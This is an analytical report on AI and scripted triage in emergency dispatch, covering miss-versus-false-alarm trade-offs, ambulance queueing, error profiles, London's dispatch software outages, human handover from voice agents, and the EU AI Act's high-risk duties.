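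In Copenhagen, acting on every alert from the model would have meant sending about 28 unneeded ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. That would have been worthwhile if missing an arrest was worse than sending those 28 ambulances. About 18% of the alerts were correct, but dispatchers had already recognised most of those arrests. Among the roughly 1,570 flagged patients for whom an alert could still have changed the response, only 54 (3.4%) were in arrest.

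One way to weigh a missed arrest against 28 unneeded responses is to estimate the cost per life saved. At the rate in the trial, about 37 of the 54 callers would have received CPR instructions. If compressions raised these patients' chance of survival from 8% to 12%, one or two more people would have lived, with roughly 1,000 ambulance responses for each life saved. If each response cost €500, that would be about €500,000 per life, which many health services might accept. This calculation is rough because it assumes the survival gain, which Blomberg and colleagues did not measure, and ignores what else those ambulances could have been doing.

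An alert can prompt a repeat question about breathing instead of an ambulance. Asking again takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability than 3.4%. A service can set one threshold for repeating a question, another for starting CPR instructions and a third for sending a crew with a doctor.

Other studies imply very different trade-offs between missed emergencies and unneeded responses. The table shows the trade-off for each change, or each decision to keep an existing rule, as a ratio calculated from the published counts and rates.

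| Choice | Extra unneeded responses | Extra cases caught | Unneeded responses per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen: act on every cardiac arrest alert | 1,519 ambulances | 54 | 28 |
| King County: offer CPR instructions for every unconscious patient | 380 offers of instructions | 14 | 27 |
| Singapore: keep dispatchers' priorities instead of the model's, per 1,000 cases | 146 urgent responses | 14 | 10 |
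| Quebec: use the province's priorities instead of the standard ones | About 6,100 urgent responses | About 890 | 7 |
| Swiss trauma centre: keep calling the team for all car and truck passengers | 257 team call-outs | 8 | 32 |
| Swiss trauma centre: keep calling the team for moderately reduced consciousness | 28 team call-outs | 9 | 3 |

The two Swiss rows come from *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a three-year study of one hospital's criteria for calling out its trauma team. If the hospital considers a missed severe injury as bad as ten unneeded call-outs, it should drop the rule about car and truck passengers and keep the one about consciousness. Overall error rates would not have shown this, because they combine the two rules, and the passenger rule causes more unneeded call-outs for each severe injury it catches. Researchers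 also use this kind of trade-off, called net clinical benefit, to compare whole triage tools, as in *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma*.

The rows are not directly comparable, because offering CPR instructions takes far fewer resources than sending an ambulance, and a missed arrest is worse than most other misses. But a service can use them to check whether its choices are consistent. Finland, for example, treats its top two priorities as urgent. Crews judged 25% of patients at the second level to be urgent and 4% at the third. By the decision rule, this cutoff makes sense only if one miss is as bad as 3 to 24 unneeded responses. A Finnish official who considered a miss as bad as 50 unneeded responses would have to treat the third level as urgent too.

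The rule works only if the probability is roughly right. Dispatchers don't estimate probabilities as numbers, and some models rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities of an emergency. A service can avoid both problems by using the share of past patients with each code whose cases turned out to be urgent, if it has followed those patients up.

### When an unneeded ambulance causes a miss

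So far, C_over has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how many ambulances are free, because over-triage can reduce local ambulance coverage, as *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* notes.

A simple model shows how quickly delays become more likely. It assumes that an area has ten ambulances, calls arrive at random, and each call occupies an ambulance for an hour on average. The standard queueing formula then gives the chance that a caller has to wait for an ambulance to become free.

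| Ambulance calls per hour | Chance that no ambulance is free |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 8 | 41% |

One unneeded dispatch per hour raises that chance by 6 percentage points on a quiet evening, when it brings the hourly total from five to six, and by 19 points on a busy evening, when it brings the total from seven to eight.

This limits how much over-triage can be justified, however highly a service values a life. Suppose each unneeded response had a 5% chance of delaying another patient, and the delay did as much harm as missing an arrest. Copenhagen's 1,519 extra ambulances would then have delayed about 76 emergencies to recognise 54 arrests. At a 3.6% chance, the harm and benefit would be equal. However, most delayed patients would lose only a few minutes and would not be in cardiac arrest. If a delay did a tenth as much harm as a missed arrest, the extra ambulances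 would do more harm than good only if the chance of delay exceeded about 36%.

Some over-triage does not use an extra ambulance. A patient with a sprained ankle who gets a high priority may have been due an ambulance later anyway, so the mistake changes the order in which patients get help rather than the number of journeys. It still harms whoever moves down the queue. Sending a crew to someone who could have seen a pharmacist adds a journey.

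The threshold should therefore rise as ambulances run out. For example, a service could send an ambulance urgently at a 3% chance of an emergency when eight are free, and at 10% when only one is. But two callers with the same symptoms would then get different responses depending on how many ambulances were free, which is harder to explain to staff and to a bereaved family. When patients are already waiting, a ranking like the Swedish one avoids this problem, because the dispatcher only has to decide who needs the next ambulance most.

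### What an average miss rate leaves out

Two systems that each miss 10% of emergencies can differ greatly in safety. One may miss mild cases at random, while the other misses every patient who faints before finishing a sentence. A buyer or regulator therefore needs an error profile, which is a breakdown of the misses and false alarms.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Misses by severity | In Vaud, 18%, 12%, 3% and 2% of patients, from the mildest urgent level to the most severe |
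| Misses by condition | In Quebec, 31% of urgent patients coded "sick person" but none with chest pain |
| Misses by caller group | In Oslo, severely injured patients over 66 had 1.7 times the odds of a low priority that younger adults had |
| Time lost | In Arizona, recognising an arrest took 45 seconds longer when callers described abnormal breathing |
| False alarms per shift | In Copenhagen, about four per eight-hour shift across the whole centre, if the system had run without interruption and shown every alert |
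| Chance of correcting a miss | Rarely published |

The severity figures are more reassuring than Vaud's average of 14%, because the misses were concentrated among patients in less danger. A service can break down its misses by condition only if someone records the condition. In Vaud, 84% of the missed patients had the keyword "undefined problem", so the keywords are little help in working out what dispatchers had failed to recognise. The crew's or hospital's diagnosis would be more useful.

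The profile should also separate mistakes from deliberate choices. In 36 of Vaud's urgent cases, a doctor who had already seen the patient chose not to request lights and siren, mostly for palliative care. Dami and colleagues suggest leaving such patients out of the count of missed emergencies. If they were included, a system that sent an ambulance with lights and siren to every dying patient would look safer than one that respected their wishes.

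Time lost matters because late recognition still counts as a success when sensitivity is calculated. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest after four minutes raises sensitivity as much as one who recognises it after 40 seconds, although the first patient's chances are much worse. Reporting the share of arrests recognised within one minute and within two would show the difference. For automated alerts, the useful figure is how much sooner the alert comes than the dispatcher's own recognition.

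Whether someone can correct a miss may matter more than how often misses happen. If a model fails to flag a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher is still on the phone and may notice. If a voice agent ends the call, the caller has to ring again. A nurse may call back a patient on a waiting list, but not one whom staff have removed from it. Hospital data suggest that later correction is unreliable. According to the American College of Surgeons, about half of critically injured patients who first arrive at a lower-level trauma centre never get transferred to a higher-level one. A dispatch service could measure how well it corrects misses by recording how many low-priority calls staff upgraded, how long that took, and who noticed the problem.

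### How many calls it takes to show that misses are rare

A system may miss no emergencies in a test because the test included very few. If a system misses a share *m* of emergencies, the chance that it misses none among *n* emergencies is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with no misses, which is about 3 ÷ *n* for large *n*.

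| True cases tested, no misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a miss rate below about 1%, a service needs 300 true cases without a miss. In Copenhagen, where cardiac arrests make up 0.66% of emergency calls, 300 arrests occur in about 45,000 calls, or roughly three months. If 6% of those arrest calls involved a language barrier, as in King County, collecting 300 such cases would take more than four years.

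No published model or dispatch centre comes close to a 1% miss rate for cardiac arrest, so a realistic test will include misses. If a system misses 45 of 300 arrests (15%), its true miss rate is probably between 11% and 20%. The perfect-score calculation is more relevant to narrow promises, such as never giving low priority to a patient whom the caller describes as unconscious and not breathing.

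The calculation also assumes that researchers find every miss. If follow-up detects only half of them, finding no misses in 300 cases is compatible with a miss rate of 2%. Misses are hardest to detect among callers who got no ambulance, because no crew examined them. The evidence also applies only to the system tested, so the service has to test again after a developer retrains a model, changes its threshold or connects new speech recognition software. The service can do much of this testing in a day by replaying stored recordings, but replays cannot show how dispatchers will react.

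### Better than what?

The most natural comparison is with the dispatchers who take the calls now, because they will keep taking them if the service changes nothing. On this view, a system that misses 15% of cardiac arrests is an improvement where dispatchers miss 22%, and rejecting it because it is imperfect would lead to more deaths. If the system alerts dispatchers rather than replacing them, though, the fair comparison is between dispatchers with and without the alerts, as in the Copenhagen trial.

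Current practice can also be too easy to beat. In Denmark, the share of cardiac arrests recognised rose from 82% to 93% after training and strict use of the existing protocol. At the Swiss trauma centre, under-triage was 20%, but the researchers calculated that correct use of the existing criteria would have cut it to 4.6% while raising over-triage from 76% to 87%. A service that compares a new model only with its present performance may pay for software when training would have achieved more. Comparing the model with the best protocol avoids this, but that comparison is realistic only if the service would pay for continued training and staff would follow the protocol outside a study.

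An absolute limit protects callers in places where current practice is poor. It is easy to audit, and a vendor cannot meet it by choosing a weak centre as the baseline. However, it can block an improvement. If dispatchers miss 20% of emergencies and a new system would miss 10%, a 5% limit rules out the new system and the 20% miss rate continues. Experts can also agree on a number that hospitals could reach only with several times their capacity, as the trauma target shows.

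The decision to switch on a triage system should depend mainly on whether patients would do better than they do now, and the decision to buy one should depend on what the same money would achieve if spent on training or staff. Absolute limits make most sense for errors that no competent dispatcher would make, such as closing a call from someone who has said that a patient is not breathing.

### Does a new kind of error count for more?

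Replacing dispatchers' judgement with a model's also changes which patients are missed. On Copenhagen's 2014 recordings, the model flagged 117 arrests that dispatchers had missed but failed to flag 10 that they had recognised. If it had replaced the dispatchers, those ten patients would have lost the help they got. The replacement would be a net loss only if each new miss were considered at least nearly 12 times as bad as each old one.

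New errors deserve extra weight partly because staff do not yet know how to catch them. Supervisors know that callers mistake gasping for breathing, and they train dispatchers to ask again. They have less experience with fluent translations that reverse the caller's meaning, or with transcripts that seem calm because they leave out the caller's crying. A faulty update, like a faulty script, can also repeat the same mistake on every similar call until someone notices.

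A missed cardiac arrest harms the patient just as much whether the mistake is familiar or new. Giving extra weight to every new error means accepting more deaths overall, among people the present system already fails. Services may not control familiar errors well either, since many never check what happened to callers who got no ambulance.

The better reasons for giving machine errors extra weight are therefore practical. A service can count an error as worse because nobody is likely to correct it, or because one fault could affect hundreds of calls before anyone finds it. It can measure both risks and reduce the extra weight as it gets better at detecting the error. If it counts an error as worse only because a machine made it, evidence could not change the weight.

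## When should a person take over, and what do the rules require?

A person should take over an emergency call when the automated system has low confidence in its result, when it is wrong despite high confidence, and when it stops working. Services need a different way to detect each problem, and a caller who needs a person waits until a dispatcher is free. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate emergency calls as high-risk, but an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

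### Unsure, wrong or offline

| State of the system | What can reveal it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Low confidence, or an answer outside a fixed rule | The software transfers the call to a dispatcher |
| Confidently wrong | The dispatcher's own hearing, a protest or second call from the caller, a nurse's review | The dispatcher or nurse overrules it |
| Offline or failing | Technical monitoring, or staff who notice slow screens | The duty manager moves the whole room to manual working |

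When the software is uncertain, it can start the transfer itself, which makes this the easiest problem to handle. ALLMTS gives no recommendation when every answer to its guideline's questions is "no", and a service could send those cases straight to a nurse. A confidence threshold works only if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The model in the Swedish trial was wrong more often at low confidence, though the difference was modest. New Orleans uses a fixed rule instead of a threshold, and its crash agent keeps only callers who say "yes".

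Software that is confident in a wrong answer will not refer the call to a person. The four voice systems that ended a callback with a crying woman signalled no uncertainty, so someone else had to notice the mistake. When an agent handles a call with no person listening, the caller may be the only one who knows something went wrong. A second call is therefore a valuable warning, and a service can send every repeat call from the same number or address to a person, who also checks the first call.

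A dispatcher who sees no alert cannot tell whether the model found nothing or never processed the call, unless the screen shows that the system is down. In Copenhagen's trial, the model often did not process calls.

### How long does a returned caller wait?

The New Orleans agent answers only when every dispatcher is busy, so callers it sends back join a queue. Suppose a centre has six dispatchers, all on calls that last three minutes on average. Between them they finish a call every 30 seconds. If call lengths vary randomly and nobody hangs up, the average wait is

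(callers ahead + 1) × average call length ÷ number of dispatchers

| Dispatchers, all busy | Wait with nobody ahead | Wait with four callers ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 min 30 s | 7 min 30 s |
| 4 | 45 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 6 | 30 s | 2 min 30 s |
| 10 | 18 s | 1 min 30 s |

Suppose a man who lives above the scene of a crash calls because his wife has collapsed. The agent greets him and asks about the crash, which takes perhaps 15 seconds. He then waits behind four other callers at the centre with six dispatchers, and a dispatcher speaks to him 165 seconds after he called. In King County, the typical bystander who followed a dispatcher's instructions had started compressions by 148 seconds. If the rest of his call goes at King County's pace, his wife gets her first compression after more than five minutes. By the usual estimate that survival falls 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR, the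 165-second delay cuts her chances by 19% to 28%.

That is an average, and about one caller in ten in his position would wait more than four minutes for a dispatcher. If the software put him at the back of the queue, he would wait another 30 seconds, because with calls arriving at four a minute, one more caller would get ahead of him while he talked to the agent.

Most of this delay would exist without the agent. If ten people calling about the crash had also been ahead of him, he would have waited seven and a half minutes. An agent that persuaded all ten to hang up would save him almost five of those minutes, so it can be good for him on balance. But promising callers that they can always reach a person means little when the agent answers only because no person is free.

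A centre can shorten the wait for returned callers by making other callers wait longer. Moving the man to the front of the queue would cut his wait for a dispatcher to 30 seconds and add 30 seconds for each of the four people he passed. Reserving one of the six dispatchers for returned calls would usually let him through at once, but the fifth person in the ordinary queue would then wait three minutes instead of two and a half. The better choice depends on what share of returned callers have an urgent problem, which no centre has published.

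### London's failures in 1992 and 2017

When dispatch software fails, every caller needs manual handling at the same time. This has happened repeatedly at London's ambulance service, and the failures show that how well manual handling works depends on preparation and on how busy the night is.

The London Ambulance Service moved fully to computer-aided dispatch on 26 October 1992. Until then, staff had used the computer alongside printed copies of each call, which let them correct an ambulance's status by hand and override the computer's choice of vehicle, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). For the launch, managers removed the printed copies, rearranged the control room and told staff to send only the ambulances that the computer proposed.

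The software needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio blind spots and unpressed status buttons kept corrupting that information, and staff in unfamiliar positions were less able to spot the errors. The computer sent two vehicles to the same incident or chose a vehicle that was too far away. Warning messages piled up until they scrolled off the screen. Patients' families rang again to ask where the ambulance was, and the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes.

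Crews carried fewer patients on each of the two worst days than on an average October day, so demand does not explain the collapse. The inquiry concluded that the system "did what it had been designed to do", so technical monitoring would have shown it working while patients waited.

The service went back to using the computer with paper, and on 4 November the computer crashed. A programming error had used up a little memory each time the system dispatched an ambulance, and after three weeks none remained. The standby server did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that staff had added. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, then worked entirely on paper. The crash happened shortly after two in the morning and caused little disruption.

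Digital Health's *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD* (2017) repeats a report that linked the 1992 failure to 30 deaths. The inquiry into that failure asked the media to make clear that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. The figure is therefore an allegation, although inquests held by early 1993 could not rule out harm to other patients.

The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes how an upgrade made 18 months before the outage had stopped the database from emptying its "recycle bin" properly. On New Year's Day the clean-up used all the computer's capacity, and by 00.30 the system was unusable. The service usually gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 am, but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day.

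Staff switched to a card index with the same triage questions as the software. They had trained on it regularly, but it was much slower and could not keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy with their own New Year calls and could give little help, so other emergency services answered 494 calls. Engineers had the software running again within 90 minutes, but entering the paper records and returning to normal took four more hours.

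One patient who died may have waited longer because of the outage and the volume of calls. The dispatcher gave the call the second-highest priority because the patient was conscious and breathing, then stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient deteriorated. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes later, too late to save the patient. The reviews found no other significant harm.

That April, the service switched off the software overnight for maintenance, but the update failed and staff worked on paper until 13:30 the next day. The service measured no delays and diverted no calls. The paper system coped that night, which was quiet and planned for, but it failed on the busiest night of the year. HSJ's *hundreds waited hours for ambulances after software failure* reports another London outage in which staff worked on paper for 15 hours and hundreds of patients waited hours.

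Changes to software preceded most of these failures. According to Digital Health, an upgrade also caused nine crashes in two weeks in 2006, and a switch to new software forced the control room back to paper before the system finally went live in March 2012. A service that installs or retrains a triage model should therefore have its manual system ready that day.

### What working on paper requires

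The South East Coast Ambulance Service in England has published a plan for failures of its computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, the *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023). Under the procedure, a laptop in each contact centre keeps a live copy of the calls in progress, with basic details. When the system fails, staff print that list so that they do not lose track of patients already waiting. Managers hand out action cards listing each person's tasks. They suspend training and office work to bring trained staff back to the phones, and may suspend breaks. Clinicians who work from home return to the control room.

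Dispatchers write each call on a card, and a runner carries it to a "gatekeeper" who stands between the staff answering calls and those sending ambulances. The gatekeeper checks that the card has ten items, including the time, the address, a phone number, the reason for the call and whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and sends it back if any are missing. A senior clinician looks through the waiting cards, ideally every half hour, for patients who need a phone call or a higher priority.

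Under the plan, people do jobs that software normally does in the background, such as passing calls on and checking that no field is blank, so extra staff are needed just when each call takes longer. Callers also do some of the work. Staff on the 111 advice line tell people already on the phone to ring again to reach another provider, or to call 999 if their condition is life-threatening.

New Orleans would also need to switch off its agent and leave all calls to dispatchers if the dispatch software failed. The agent gets its list of live crashes from that software, according to GovTech, so the list would go out of date.

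### Handing over a call

The safest default is for a person to take the call, as in New Orleans. An automated agent that handles other calls should keep a call only if it has a positive reason to, and it should transfer the caller after a second failed question.

Callers also need a way to demand a person. A spoken word such as "operator" would not work for people who speak little English, cannot speak or do not realise they are talking to a machine. A key press would help some of them. In other cases, the system could treat any distress in the voice as a request for a person, although laboratory tests suggest that current systems cannot yet detect distress reliably.

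A transferred caller should not have to repeat information they have already given. An agent that passes on the address could save much of the time dispatchers spend getting it, especially from callers with a language barrier. SECAmb's card is a good model for what else to pass on, because it holds only what a dispatcher needs to act. A dispatcher cannot read a full transcript while listening to a frightened caller, though the transcript is useful as a record.

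The dispatcher should read the address back to the caller in case the agent misheard it, which takes less time than asking for it. The dispatcher should also ask again whether the patient is breathing, even if the agent recorded a "yes", because callers often say yes when the patient is gasping.

### Keeping dispatchers able to work alone

Outages are rare enough that staff can get out of practice. The London Ambulance Service listed ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, lasting about 33 hours in total, or roughly 0.13% of the time. The control room had five shift teams, so a typical dispatcher would have been on duty for about two of the outages. An early recommendation called for 2.5 planned maintenance shutdowns a year, which would give each team one rehearsal every two years. The service then scheduled a rehearsal for every team in 2017.

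Managers cannot bring in staff from elsewhere on the day they are needed. The service considered training other employees to answer calls, but the organisation that licenses its triage system must certify anyone who does.

Machine learning could also weaken dispatchers' ability to recognise an emergency without a prompt. Even if Copenhagen's dispatchers took every call themselves, each would handle only about one cardiac arrest a month. If an automated agent took the simple calls, new dispatchers would have fewer easy cases to learn on before they faced hard ones.

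Neither dispatch trial measured whether dispatchers became worse at working without the model after using it. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop does not prove that the doctors lost skill, but it is large enough to justify checking whether dispatchers do.

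Regular simulated calls are one remedy, and a randomised trial showed that such training improves recognition of difficult cardiac arrests. Switching the model off during some shifts would also give dispatchers practice.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a tool that listens to a call, compares it with past calls and helps the dispatcher recognise a life-threatening emergency. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert fits this description. Another example is a tool that ranks callers who are still in the queue. Both example tools are high-risk even though a person makes the decision.

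Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk in the draft, because it does not evaluate the call. A transcription error could still mislead a dispatcher, so the classification depends more on the tool's purpose than on the harm it could do. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Finland's ERICA, even though ERICA sets the priority itself.

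The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

Three articles matter most for human fallback.

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.
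- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, and resilience to faults, for example through backup systems. It sets no minimum sensitivity.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system to give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

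These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). It moved the starting date of Articles 14, 15 and 26 but left the articles otherwise unchanged.

| Case | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
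| New emergency-call systems on the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities, already in service at the starting date | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant redesign |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026, unchanged |

The 2030 deadline for public authorities probably covers only systems already in service, because it appears in a paragraph about those systems. Cooley presents it as the deadline for all public authorities' systems. A centre that buys a new alert in 2028 would probably have to comply at once, while a centre that installs one in 2027 could run it for almost three years before having to comply.

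The medical-device route applies to triage software that has a medical purpose and needs an outside assessment under device law. European device rules require this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and place the software in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death. A cardiac arrest alert that counts as a device would therefore face stricter checks under device law, but would have eight more months before the AI Act's duties began.

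### Britain, the United States and professional bodies

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a named clinician responsible for safety, a log of hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards apply to scripted triage as well as machine learning, which is useful because several of the deaths in England that coroners examined involved a gap in a script.

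In the United States, federal device law exempts some decision-support software, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An alert that gives no reasons would fail that test. GovTech reports that there is little national policy on AI in emergency response beyond device law. In Seattle, governance "is not matching the stakes", according to Jevan Hutson of the University of Washington, quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026).

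State laws address parts of the problem. California's AB 3030 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI writes messages about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a person. The law does not name 911 centres. Wisconsin requires its 911 centres to coach callers through CPR or transfer them to a centre that can, which helps preserve a skill dispatchers would need in an outage.

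Professional guidance was mostly written for human dispatchers. The National Emergency Number Association, the American professional body, asks centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. If a centre counted an automated agent's greeting as an answer, it could meet that target while callers were still waiting for a person. Centres should therefore also measure the time until a person answers. In Europe, the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* advises that the Act will not ban these systems but that emergency services will have to review some practices.

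### Is "a human makes the final decision" a safeguard?

Suppliers and services often answer safety concerns by saying that a person is in charge. Carbyne's chief technology officer told GovTech that AI needs controls under which "a human makes the final decision" about when and how it acts. But dispatchers do not decide every call his company's agent handles. When a caller says yes and hangs up after hearing that help is on the way, the caller has made the decision, and no dispatcher decides anything about that call.

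When dispatchers make the decision, the two trials point to opposite failures. Copenhagen's dispatchers gained almost nothing from the model's alerts, while Swedish dispatchers trusted their model nearly as much when it showed low confidence as when it showed high confidence. The researchers calculated that some patients in both trials missed out on help because dispatchers could overrule the model, but nobody has measured how many patients this protected from the model's mistakes.

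A dispatcher can correct a model only with information the model lacks, such as the sound of a caller crying when the software processes only a transcript. A dispatcher who sees just a score and a recommendation has no such information. Dispatchers also need time to think, and managers who will accept a reasonable decision to disagree. Seattle's promise not to penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt meets only the last of these conditions.

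Article 14 requires providers to design for effective oversight but doesn't specify how to prove that it works. A service could test its oversight by slipping wrong advice into simulated calls and counting how often dispatchers follow it. If 60 dispatchers each took five such calls a year, the 300 results would be enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points.
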